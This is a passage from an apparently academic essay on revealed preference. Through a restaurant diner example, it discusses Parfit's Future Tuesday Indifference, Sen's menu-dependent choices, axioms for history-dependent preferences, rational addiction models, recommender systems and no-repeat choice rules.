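Podgorski leaves it to the reader whether to reject these views or accept that Garfield may be rational. In either case, Garfield's preference is transitive, like that of Parfit's man, so the consistency conditions can't exclude it. Even if Parfit is right that such a preference is irrational, an observer can't rule it out for that reason, because people can have irrational preferences. The observer might still give it a very low credence because it is rare (Parfit describes his examples as imaginary).

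Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Street considers two readings of the case. In one, the man's preference changes at midnight. On Monday he is happy to have agony scheduled for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. In the other reading, his indifference lasts through Tuesday. Street imagines a man called Indy who feels pain on Tuesdays but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while touching hot coals. Indy doesn't seem so irrational, because he arguably doesn't suffer from the pain in the ordinary way.

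Chappell objects that Indy's preference may depend on how he experiences pain, which happens to change on Tuesdays, rather than on Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one day that he no longer minded pain and infer from this that it was Tuesday.

Chappell proposes a choice that would show whether Indy is indifferent to Tuesdays in Parfit's sense. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine makes the Tuesday suffering feel exactly as it would on another day, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is indifferent to Tuesdays, but the choice no longer seems reasonable, because he would not be detached from the suffering.

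This is a convincing objection to using Indy to defend Parfit's man. It is weaker as an argument that Parfit's man is irrational, because Chappell relies on intuition and a follower of Hume could disagree. But an observer can use the same method without settling that dispute. To find out whether someone cares about a day or about something that usually happens on that day, the observer needs a case where one occurs without the other.

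### Choosing by the menu

A preference may also depend on the menu of available options. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Suppose that A, B, C and D are now slices of one cake, from largest to smallest. The diner takes B when all four are on the plate. If A is gone, they take C, although B is still there.

The diner's choices violate a condition called contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from one menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. They therefore also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which implies this condition, and no ranking of the four slices fits them. The diner is still completely predictable, because the rule determines the choice from each of the eleven menus.

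The diner takes B from the full plate, probably because they like cake and want to be polite. An observer who sees only plates with two slices would not predict this. The diner always takes the smaller of two slices, so all six choices fit a ranking of D, C, B, A. The observer therefore concludes that the diner likes small slices and wrongly predicts D from the full plate.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to choice, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In another of his examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when two are left in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left, because the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. To someone who knew only what the guest chose, this would look like a reversal of preference.

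Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish cases like these from ones where the menu provides information. They take an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's work in the 1950s. A restaurant customer offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. The customer wants steak only if the kitchen is good, and believes that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails.

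The customer cares about the quality of the steak, which one can describe without mentioning the menu. Whether an apple is the last one, or a slice the largest, depends on what else is on offer. An observer could test for this difference by telling the customer in advance that the kitchen is excellent. The longer menu should then have no further effect on the order, whereas A will still be the largest slice whatever the polite diner learns about the cake.

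The visitor who accepts tea but goes home when the host also offers cocaine is responding to information too. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) shows that this behaviour fits one fixed ranking of consequences. The visitor likes tea in a house without cocaine best, then going home, then tea in a house where people use cocaine, and then cocaine. Before the offer, the visitor doesn't know which kind of house this is. The offer reveals that people use cocaine there, so the visitor prefers to go home.

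### Redescribing the options

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, gives a similar reply about the cake, and argues that Sen's examples seem inconsistent only because the descriptions of the options leave out features that matter to the choice. "Slice B" isn't an adequate description if the diner cares whether B is the largest slice on the plate. B next to A and B without A are then different options, so the diner can take one and refuse the other without inconsistency. Neumann thinks the description should include only the facts the diner needs to apply their rule, such as whether B is the largest slice. It shouldn't include the norm itself, for example by calling B "the rude slice".

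Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general version of this approach, in which taking a dish from one menu may or may not count as the same choice as taking it from another. They agree that it restores consistency but think it doesn't refute Sen's main point. The observer has to know what the diner cares about to know that the description should include the size of the other slices but not the colour of the plate. This seems right, since Neumann's reply uses information about the diner's motives to show that the polite diner is consistent, and Sen claimed that such information is necessary.

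The reply also creates a problem, because the consistency conditions exclude nothing if an observer may add any feature to the description of an option. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of someone who picks an apple over a banana. They might prefer apples, want to leave the banana for someone else, or prefer whatever is on the left. They might even prefer taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. Descriptions detailed enough to allow for all of these never apply to two different choices, as with bread that counts as a new commodity every day.

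Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive. Schwarz objects that real people care about other things too, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent what they value. He says he knows of no good solution.

John Broome proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Under his principle, we should treat two outcomes as distinct when some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one, and as the same outcome otherwise. Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning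 down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's principle allows this distinction if it is rational for Maurice to care about cowardice.

The principle can't settle the dispute about Tuesdays, because applying it requires a view about which preferences are rational. If Parfit is right, two equally painful operations can't be different outcomes just because they fall on different days. The man's preferences are then contradictory, because he prefers less pain to more when both operations are on other days, but more pain to less when the worse one is on a Tuesday. If Hume's followers are right, any difference can be a basis for preference, so the principle excludes nothing.

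To predict choices, an observer also needs to know which differences people care about, including those they have no reason to care about. Suppose the diner wants B at weekends for no reason. If that is irrational, an observer who follows Broome's principle would treat B on Saturday and B on Monday as the same outcome. The 40 contradictions in the two-week record would then return, even though the observer could still predict every order from the calendar.

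Bossert and Suzumura instead keep the descriptions of the options unchanged and treat norms as conditions on choice. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one may not choose from it. The chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the options on the menu that the norm permits.

The norm forbids the polite diner to take the largest slice on any of the eleven menus. Given this norm, all eleven choices fit a preference for larger slices. From the full plate, the diner takes B, the largest of the allowed slices B, C and D. Once A is gone, B is forbidden, and the diner takes C over D. The choices from two slices reveal no preference, because the norm allows only one of the two, though they had suggested that the diner likes small slices. The observer also never learns how the diner ranks A, because A is the largest slice whenever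 it is on the menu and so is always forbidden.

Bossert and Suzumura prove which patterns of choice fit some preference under a given norm. Roughly, if a permitted dish has been revealed to be at least as good as every other permitted dish on a menu, it must be among the diner's choices from that menu. This condition is a real test if the observer knows the norm beforehand, for instance because the diner comes from a place where people consider it rude to take the largest slice. But if the observer works out the norm from the same choices, the condition rules nothing out, because a norm that forbids everything except what the diner took from each menu makes all 20,736 possible patterns of choice fit.

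### Circumstances that nobody recorded

An observer can make any record of choices fit a set of preferences in the same way, by assuming a circumstance that nobody recorded. Suppose a diner chooses among dishes A, B, C and D by rolling a four-sided die at every meal, and rolls again if the dish has sold out. The observer can assume that the diner has four moods, each with its own ranking, and that a different dish ranks first in each. If the diner was in the A mood whenever they ordered A, and so on for the other dishes, they got their favourite at every meal. Four moods are enough for any menus and any length of record. But the observer can identify each day's mood only from that day's order, so the moods don't help to predict tomorrow's order.

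The calendar is a better explanation of the two-week record because the observer knows in advance when Saturday is. A coincidence would also be unlikely. The diner ordered B or D on four of the fourteen days, and only one of the 1,001 ways to pick four days consists of the two weekends. This is strong evidence if the observer suspected beforehand that weekends mattered.

The evidence is much weaker if the observer found the pattern by searching. Suppose the observer also has a file of 10,000 irrelevant facts, such as whether a certain bus was late, and each fact was true on four random days out of the fourteen. About ten of them will match the diner's switches perfectly by chance. More data eliminates most of these matches. If each fact is true on two random days in every later week, and the diner keeps to the same pattern, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.5 after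 a third week and 0.02 after a fourth.

Observing the diner for more weeks doesn't help when other circumstances always accompany the weekend. The diner may be off work, a different cook may be in the kitchen, or the restaurant may print its weekend menu in a different order. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, illustrate the last possibility with someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer might conclude that this person prefers A, when they actually ignored the contents and took the file on top. Rubinstein and Salant argue that models of choice should include information such as the order of the files when it is available, and not only the set of options and the one chosen.

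The observer can separate some of these explanations by waiting for an unusual day. If the two cooks swap shifts one week and the diner still orders B on Saturday, the cook probably isn't the reason. A public holiday on a Monday would separate the effect of being off work from the effect of the weekend. If the diner orders A that Monday, this suggests that time off work doesn't explain the switch to B. But if the restaurant seemed as busy as on a normal Monday, the diner might still be responding to how busy it is.

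## Preferences that depend on past choices

The observer's record already shows what the diner has eaten before, which often affects what the diner chooses next. Habit makes a dish more attractive the more often the diner has had it, while satiation makes it less attractive and leads the diner to try other dishes for variety. Psychologists have found effects in both directions. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) cites Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to like things simply by encountering them often, as well as later work in which liking rises with exposure, peaks and then falls, as it might with a song played too many times. Some people seek variety even when they end up enjoying the products less, so a diner who switches dishes doesn't necessarily like the new one more.

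A diner whose past orders affect the value of today's dishes has a history-dependent preference. If no rule governs the effect, the observer needs a table with an entry for each of the 5,461 possible histories in the first week. But habit and satiation are fairly regular, and a few conditions on how past orders matter can reduce the table to a handful of numbers.

### Ranking dishes together with histories

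Dolgopolov and colleagues rank pairs, each made up of an option and a history. They write $(a,g) \succeq (b,h)$ if choosing $a$ after history $g$ is at least as good as choosing $b$ after history $h$, and $(a,g) \sim (b,h)$ if the two are equally good. The ranking is complete and transitive, and every history is finite and contains at least one choice.

Choices cannot directly show everything in this ranking. The diner has only one history on any given day, so an order can show that the diner ranks A above B after that history, but it cannot directly show how the diner ranks A after one history against A after another.

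So far the ranking may be as arbitrary as any lookup table. The first axiom that limits it is independence of self-concatenation. If $h^n$ is the history $h$ repeated $n$ times, then

$$(a,h) \sim (a,h^n)$$

A diner who has had A and then B wants A exactly as much as one who has had that sequence fifty times. This excludes diners whose preferences depend on how many times they have had a dish, such as someone who enjoys it ten times and then never wants it again.

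Independence of permutations makes the order of past choices irrelevant:

$$(a,g) \sim (a,h) \quad \text{if } g \text{ is a reordering of } h$$

The axiom excludes a diner who avoids whatever they ate yesterday, since this diner wants A more after eating A and then B than after eating B and then A. This seems the least plausible of the axioms when applied to food.

Together, the two axioms hold if and only if the value of each option depends solely on the frequencies of past choices, meaning the share of the history that each option takes up. To prove this, take two histories $g$ and $g'$ with the same shares, and let $h$ be the shortest history with those shares. Then $g$ is a reordering of $h$ repeated some number of times, say $m$, and $g'$ is a reordering of $h$ repeated $n$ times. Therefore

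$$(a,g) \sim (a,h^m) \sim (a,h) \sim (a,h^n) \sim (a,g')$$

The outer steps use independence of permutations and the inner steps use independence of self-concatenation. For example, AABB is a reordering of ABAB, and BBBAAA is a reordering of ABABAB, so both are equivalent to AB. The converse holds because neither repeating nor reordering a history changes the shares.

Under these axioms, the diner's preferences depend on the past only through how often they have eaten each dish, so if the past matters, every meal counts. Suppose instead that only the last ten meals matter. We can repeat any history that contains both A and B ten times, then reorder it to end in ten As or ten Bs, without changing the frequencies. The diner must therefore value each dish the same after ten As as after ten Bs. This applies to every pair of dishes, so the past would have no effect.

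### From frequencies to four numbers

The value of A may still depend on how often the diner has had each of the other dishes. Independence of irrelevant alternatives removes this dependence. If neither $b$ nor $c$ is $a$, then

$$(a,hb) \sim (a,hc)$$

where $hb$ is the history $h$ followed by $b$. This excludes a diner who tires of one fish dish by eating another. Combined with the first two axioms, it makes the value of each dish a function of that dish's own past share.

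Taste for variety gives the function a direction:

$$(a,h) \succeq (a,ha)$$

Having A once more never makes the next A better, so the value of each dish never rises as its share grows, which rules out habit. The opposite axiom, familiarity, makes the value rise with the share, and a further axiom allows the hump shape in the song example. A complete ban on repetition also satisfies all four axioms so far, because it depends only on whether a dish's share is zero.

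Consistency concerns how fast different dishes lose their appeal. If $g$ and $h$ are the same length, then

$$(a,g) \succeq (b,h) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (a,ga) \succeq (b,hb)$$

Suppose a diner prefers eating curry after one history of meals to eating rice after another. This preference must not reverse when we add a curry to the first history and a rice dish to the second. The requirement rules out a diner who tires of curry quickly but hardly tires of rice.

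The main theorem adds three milder conditions. Continuity means that a long enough repetition of a history outweighs whatever follows it. Non-degeneration means that for each dish some history is better than having had nothing else. Irreducibility means that each dish is strictly better than each other dish after at least one history. All eight conditions hold if and only if the ranking follows the formula

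$$v(a,h) = \bigl(1 - \varphi(a \mid h)\bigr)\,u(a)$$

where $\varphi(a \mid h)$ is the share of $a$ in the history and $u(a)$ is a positive number, the value of $a$ when its share is zero. The utilities are unique up to a common scale.

Consistency holds under this formula because another helping of the same dish shrinks both values in the same proportion. After $\ell$ meals, $1-\varphi$ is the number of meals of other dishes divided by $\ell$. Another helping raises $\ell$ by one and does not change the number of meals of other dishes.

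The formula is quite extreme, since a dish the diner has had at every meal is worth nothing, however good it is. *A Taste for Variety* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer, 2024) had used the more general form $(1-\gamma\varphi)\,u$. Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly the diner tires, not a discount factor. Dolgopolov and colleagues obtain this form for rational values of $\gamma$ below 1 by weakening consistency.

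The diner's choices from Tuesday to Sunday of the first week illustrate how much the axioms matter. There are 5,460 possible histories before these meals, and each of the four dishes has a value after each history, which makes 21,840 values.

| What may affect the value of a dish | Values to learn |
|---|---|
| The whole history | 21,840 |
| How often each dish appeared, in any order | 836 |
| The share of each dish | 644 |
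| The dish's own share | 52 |
| The dish's own share, through the formula above | 4 |

Independence of permutations accounts for most of the reduction to 52 values, since independence of self-concatenation alone would leave 21,424. The 52 comes from the thirteen possible shares for each of the four dishes, from 0 through 1/6 and 1/5 up to 1. Taste for variety doesn't reduce that number, but it puts each dish's thirteen values in order. Only the ratios of the four utilities matter, so the observer has three numbers to learn. Situations also recur now, because a dish can make up half of the meals after two days and again after eight, even though a history never comes back.

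### Tea and coffee

Suppose the diner ends each meal with tea or coffee. A first tea is worth 3, a first coffee is worth 2, and $\gamma$ is 1. If tea makes up a share $x$ of past drinks, tea is now worth $3(1-x)$ and coffee is worth $2x$, so the diner takes tea when $x$ is below 0.6 and coffee when it is above. If the two are tied, the diner takes tea.

| Day | Share of tea so far | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
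|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | 3 | 2 | Tea |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Coffee |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | Tea |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1.33 | Coffee |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | Tea |
| 6 | 3/5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Tea |

The sequence of the first five days then repeats forever, with three teas and two coffees in each round. Someone who knew the formula could predict every drink. An observer who instead assumes a fixed preference and the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ would conclude that tea is worth about 0.41 more than coffee and would give tea a 60% chance every day.

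This diner is greedy, in Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' sense of taking whatever is best today. Greed is a poor policy here because it wears out the better drink. If tea has a long-run share of $x$, the average value per drink is

$$x(1-x)\times 3 + (1-x)x \times 2 = 5x(1-x)$$

The long-run average is 1.2 at the greedy diner's share of 0.6 and 1.25 at the best share of 0.5. The loss is much larger when the options differ more. With utilities of 10 and 1, the results of Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give a long-run average of about 0.91 for the greedy policy and 2.75 for the best steady mix.

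A diner who plans for the best steady mix therefore drinks tea and coffee equally often for any two positive utilities, since these affect only the number in front of $x(1-x)$. An observer can work out the exact ratio of the utilities from a greedy diner's long-run shares but can learn nothing about it from a planner's. To interpret a record of half tea and half coffee, the observer needs to know how far ahead the diner looks.

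A weaker taste for variety may not show up in the diner's choices. With $\gamma = 0.3$, tea is still worth 2.1 to someone who has drunk nothing else, which is more than a first coffee is worth. The greedy diner then orders tea every day, just as someone with a fixed preference for it would.

### Testing the formula on a finite record

An observer can test the formula without knowing the utilities. Suppose the diner chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ after history $h_1$, then $a_2$ over $a_3$ after $h_2$, and so on until they choose $a_n$ over $a_1$ after $h_n$. Under the formula, each chosen option had at least as high a value as the rejected one. Multiplying these inequalities together puts every utility on both sides, so they all cancel:

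$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\varphi(a_i \mid h_i)\bigr) \;\ge\; \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\varphi(a_{i+1} \mid h_i)\bigr), \qquad a_{n+1}=a_1$$

The observer can calculate both sides from the record. Dolgopolov and colleagues derive a version that also covers comparisons across histories, and explain that in a finite setting, suitable utilities exist exactly when this version holds. They don't apply the test to any data.

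For tea and coffee, the condition amounts to a cutoff in the share of tea. The share on any day the diner takes coffee must be at least as high as on any day they take tea. In the six-day record, the diner takes tea at shares up to 3/5 and coffee at shares of 2/3 or more, so the record fits and implies that tea is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as coffee. Of the 64 possible six-day sequences, 24 fit some pair of utilities, so someone who tosses a coin each day has a 37.5% chance of passing, and that chance falls as the record gets longer.

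An observer can't test every axiom separately from one diner's record. Reordering a history doesn't change its length, and a diner has only one history of each length, so a single diner's choices can't reveal a violation of independence of permutations by itself. The observer can still test the joint claim that only frequencies matter. If the diner takes coffee on day 3 and tea on day 5, having chosen the two drinks equally often before each of those days, then either the claim is false or the diner was indifferent.

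### One stable preference and a stock of past consumption

Some economists explain the same behaviour without assuming that preferences change. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. In their account, people value music for the appreciation they produce from it, using time and skill. Listening builds skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to. The listener consumes more appreciation because it takes less time to produce, although they value it no more than before.

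By contrast, each use of heroin reduces the person's later capacity to produce euphoria. If their demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, they take more heroin over time but get less euphoria. Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turn this idea into a model of planning. A person's utility at each moment depends on their consumption $c$ of the habit-forming good, their consumption of everything else, and a stock $S$ that summarizes past consumption. In its simplest form, the stock changes at the rate

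$$\dot S = c - \delta S$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. The person knows all this and plans accordingly. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later, which happens when

$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cs} > -\alpha_{ss}$$

Here $\alpha_{cs}$ measures how much the stock increases the benefit of consuming a little more, $-\alpha_{ss}$ measures how quickly the stock's marginal effect worsens as the stock grows, and $\sigma$ is the person's impatience. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

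In such an addiction, a larger stock of past consumption makes the person want more of the good but enjoy a given amount less. So an observer who sees someone drinking more coffee can't conclude that coffee is making them happier.

Adding the stock to the state makes the preference Markov, which is a form of state augmentation. The same method works for the diner with a taste for variety. This diner's preferences can be described as changing with every meal, or as one fixed preference over combinations of a dish and its share of past meals. If the stock can be any function of the history, a fixed preference can represent every history-dependent preference, so the two descriptions allow the same behaviour. Their predictions can differ once someone specifies the stock and how far ahead the agent looks.

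### Behaviour that could separate the accounts

The order of past choices can affect the next choice if the stock fades, but not under the frequency formula. Suppose half the coffee stock fades each day and each cup adds 1. Coffee followed by tea leaves a stock of 0.5, while tea followed by coffee leaves a stock of 1. The share of coffee is one half in both cases, so the next choice must be the same under the frequency formula but may differ under the stock model.

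An agent's response to announcements about the future reveals whether it looks ahead. Becker and Murphy predict that people with a habit-forming good will cut back today if they expect its price to rise later. Someone who responds only to the past has no reason to cut back until the price changes. As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. But the report may also have made smoking less pleasant at the time, by causing worry or disapproval.

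Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022) ran a more direct test with handwashing in rural India. They put timed sensors in soap dispensers and told some households in advance that the returns to washing daily would change. Households that expected future monitoring immediately washed their hands more. The effects of monitoring and incentives also lasted well after they ended, as one would expect from a habit.

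This is good evidence that people look ahead, but it doesn't show that their preferences are stable. Someone who expects their tastes to change, and who cares about what they will want later, could behave the same way. Paying to restrict one's own future choices is more informative about stability. Becker and Murphy contrast their model with theories in which different personalities compete for control, and the one without the addiction joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other. In their own model, present and future choices belong to a single plan, so the person gains nothing by restricting later choices.

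Even with good data on prices, an observer can't always tell whether a preference depends on past choices. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2010) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for purchases to fit a model of rational habits, and finds that allowing for habits lets the model explain considerably more of the household data. But *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares rational habits with rational anticipation, in which people also enjoy looking forward to later consumption. Without assumptions about the form of the utility function, any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one model also fits the other, so the observer can't tell whether the diner enjoys today's tea because of having had tea yesterday or because of looking forward to tomorrow's.

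*Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) models preferences without stored utilities. It assumes that people remember which options were acceptable in which contexts, and give more weight to contexts whose menus resemble the current one, so a different set of past menus could produce a different preference. Suppose A was acceptable on 80% of lunch menus and 20% of dinner menus, and was offered equally often at both. If today's menu makes lunch three times as relevant as dinner, A has a desirability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

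### When the observer also sets the menu

A recommender system, such as one on a video site or shopping platform, infers people's preferences from their choices and also selects the options they choose from. If those preferences depend on past choices, the system's recommendations change the preferences it is inferring.

Suppose a restaurant has four dishes and offers a diner two of them each day. The diner likes familiar food and gives each dish a score of 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of past orders, then picks from the menu with probabilities proportional to the scores. The restaurant always offers A, together with whichever other dish the diner has had least. In the long run, A makes up about 86% of the orders. If the restaurant always offers B instead, an identical diner ends up ordering B about 86% of the time. If both diners are then offered A and B, the first picks A about 86% of the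 time and the second about 14%, so their choices from the same menu don't reveal that they score dishes by the same rule.

*Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a general version of this problem. In each of $T$ rounds, a recommender shows a menu of $k$ out of $n$ items and earns a reward that depends on which item the agent chooses. The scores are unknown functions of the past shares, and the rewards can change in any way from round to round. Agarwal and Brown measure performance by regret, the amount by which the recommender's total reward falls short of a benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

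No algorithm can guarantee this against the best fixed way of drawing menus, even if it knows the scoring functions exactly. This is because some later rewards are available only to a recommender that committed early to an irreversible course. Agarwal and Brown therefore use a weaker benchmark, the set of item mixes that a recommender can induce immediately whatever the agent's history. Their algorithm has regret of roughly $T^{3/4}$ against the best sufficiently varied mix in this set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

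The guarantee requires every item to keep some minimum appeal. It also requires that behaviour near one mix of past choices be enough to predict behaviour at every other mix, because the mix changes slowly once the history is long. To raise the share of tea from one third to two thirds, the diner has to drink as many teas as all their past drinks combined, and going back takes as many coffees as the new total. Starting from three drinks, ten of these shifts bring the total to 3,072, or more than eight years of daily drinks. Agarwal and Brown prove that visiting many widely separated mixes can take exponentially many rounds, even for a recommender that can dictate every choice. They see this as an argument for varied recommendations, which keep people away from habits that are hard to reverse.

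A recommender has more power when the agent gradually forgets past choices. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies agents whose older choices count for less. If scores also stay within a constant factor of a linear increase with familiarity, the recommender can compete with almost any mix of items, including one in which the agent picks the most rewarding item nearly every time. When the agent's memory covers about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, the best regret is again roughly $T^{3/4}$.

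Without such structure, the problem is much harder. Even with fixed rewards and a full description of the preferences, it is NP-hard to approximate the highest reward from a mix that can sustain itself, so there is probably no efficient general method. When memories are short, every algorithm also fails for a very long time on some smooth preferences.

In both papers the reward belongs to the recommender, so low regret doesn't mean the agent is better off. The agents also choose without looking ahead, unlike the households in India. Someone who understood the system might order a dish today to influence tomorrow's menu.

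The restaurant could find out whether its first diner really prefers A by promoting B for a while. If the diner forgets past meals quickly, the restaurant will find out quickly. But if every past meal counts equally and the diner has already eaten 1,000 meals, 86% of them A, then B would need at least 814 more meals to overtake A, even if the diner ordered only B.

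## Preferences that forbid repeating a choice

A diner who is tired of A may still order it if the other dishes are bad enough. But some people refuse to have the same thing twice, however good it was. Some readers never reread a novel, and some travellers never return to a country. This no-repeat preference is an extreme form of history dependence, and it can make a diner who clearly ranks the dishes seem to have no preference among them.

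### A strict rule and a weaker one

Under the strict rule, the diner never orders a dish they have had before. Under the weaker rule, they never order the same dish twice in a row. If $M$ is the menu and $h$ is the history, the permitted dishes are

$$\text{strict: } \{a \in M : a \text{ is not in } h\} \qquad \text{weaker: } \{a \in M : a \text{ is not the last entry in } h\}$$

Neither rule determines the diner's choice unless it permits only one dish. The diner still needs a ranking, so suppose they rank the dishes A, B, C, D and always take the best permitted one.

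The frequency formula for a taste for variety can't represent the weaker rule, because that rule depends on the order of past meals. It permits A if the last two meals were A then B, but not if they were B then A, although A's share is the same in both cases. The strict rule depends only on whether a dish's share of past meals is zero, but the formula doesn't fit it either, since under the formula a thousand meals of B would restore A to almost its full value.

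Under the weaker rule, the diner orders A, B, A, B and so on forever. An observer who assumes fixed tastes and the Boltzmann rule would conclude that A and B are equally good and that C and D are much worse. An observer who knows the rule can tell from the first two orders that A ranks first and B second. Neither observer will learn whether the diner prefers C to D.

Under the strict rule, the diner has used up all four dishes by Thursday, and the rule doesn't determine what happens on Friday. The diner may eat elsewhere, start a new round in which all four dishes are permitted again, or drop the rule and order A every day from then on. A diner who starts a new round and one who drops the rule both order A on Friday, so the observer can't tell them apart until Saturday, when the first orders B and the second orders A again.

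Banning a dish for three meals after the diner eats it is even harder to tell apart from starting a new round every four days. Both rules produce A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D as long as the menu stays full. They differ if A sells out on the first Friday. The diner starting a new round takes B, while the diner under the three-meal ban has just had B, C and D and can't order anything.

### What four different meals reveal

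Suppose the observer sees the strict diner order A on Monday, B on Tuesday, C on Wednesday and D on Thursday, with all four dishes on offer every day.

An observer who assumes fixed Boltzmann tastes takes each dish's probability to be the same from day to day, so the probability of the record is the product of the four dishes' probabilities. This product is largest, at 1/256, when each probability is 1/4. The observer therefore concludes that the diner likes all four dishes equally. The observer from the earlier inference, who started with a one-third credence that the diner was indifferent, would now be about 75% confident of it.

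An observer who knows the rule can infer the full ranking, because the rule removes one dish from the diner's options each day. Thursday's order adds no information, since D was the only dish left. A diner with the same ranking but no such rule would order A every day, and so would reveal much less.

This reading assumes that the diner takes the best dish first. If the dishes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the diner doesn't discount the future, each of the 24 orders is worth 6, so the diner has no reason to choose one over another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the order A, B, C, D is worth 5.61 and the reverse is worth 4.71. But a diner who likes looking forward to something might save the best dish until last, and the observer would then get the ranking backwards.

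The observer may also doubt whether the diner has a ranking. A diner who avoids repeats but otherwise picks at random has a 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24 chance of producing this record. A diner with a fixed ranking produces it exactly when that ranking is A, B, C, D, so an observer who considers all 24 possible rankings equally likely also gives the record a probability of 1/24 under this hypothesis. One run can't distinguish the two hypotheses, though it is almost 11 times as likely under either of them as under independent random picks.

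### A second run

In a new round, a diner with a fixed ranking will order the dishes in the same sequence again, but the other two diners probably won't.

| Hypothesis | First run | Same order again | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any dish at random each day | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/65,536 |
| Avoids repeats, otherwise random | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/576 |
| Avoids repeats, fixed but unknown ranking | 1/24 | 1 | 1/24 |

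If the observer considered only the last two hypotheses and gave them equal credence after the first run, a matching second run raises the credence in a fixed ranking to 96%. A different order rules out a fixed ranking, provided that the diner never makes a mistake. If the diner instead applies the Boltzmann rule to the dishes not yet chosen, with values of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D and $\beta = 1$, they choose the dishes in that order in only about 31% of runs. The observer would then need several runs to tell the two hypotheses apart.

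The second run also has to follow a real reset. Psychologists have studied this with rats in the radial-arm maze, whose arms lead out from a centre like the spokes of a wheel. In the usual version, each arm holds some food, and the experimenter doesn't replace it until the next run. Fitzgerald, Isler and colleagues (1985) write in *Maze patrolling by rats with and without food reward* that rats in eight-arm mazes typically make more than seven choices before they re-enter an arm.

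Roberts and Dale (1981), in *Remembrance of places lasts*, tested whether rats clear their memory between runs on the same day. The rats made few errors at the start of each new run, which is consistent with a reset. But their first choices strongly tended to avoid the arms they had entered last in the previous run, and their accuracy fell faster than it had in the first run of the day. Roberts and Dale conclude that the rats did not reset. An observer can also wrongly assume a reset with the diner. Suppose the diner orders A and B, goes on holiday, and orders C and D after coming back. If the observer treats the return as a fresh start, the diner's ranking will seem to have changed, when the diner was just finishing the round.

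A diner may also repeat the same sequence of dishes in a second round for reasons unrelated to taste. One who works down the printed menu, for example, would order A, B, C, D every time. Roberts and Dale's rats developed a similar habit of entering adjacent maze arms, which let them avoid repeats by going around in a circle. Roberts and Dale dealt with this by forcing the rats into randomly selected arms before letting them choose. The restaurant could do the same by serving C at the start of a round. A diner working down the menu would then order D, while one who ranks A first would order A.

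### Why the consistency test fails

Tuesday's order breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the diner chooses B from the same menu they chose A from on Monday. By Thursday, there are six pairs of days, and the two choices in each pair contradict each other, even though the diner has followed one ranking and one rule throughout.

If we repair the test by counting the record of past choices as part of the circumstances, no order can contradict another, because no history ever recurs. A diner who rolled a die at every meal would then pass too.

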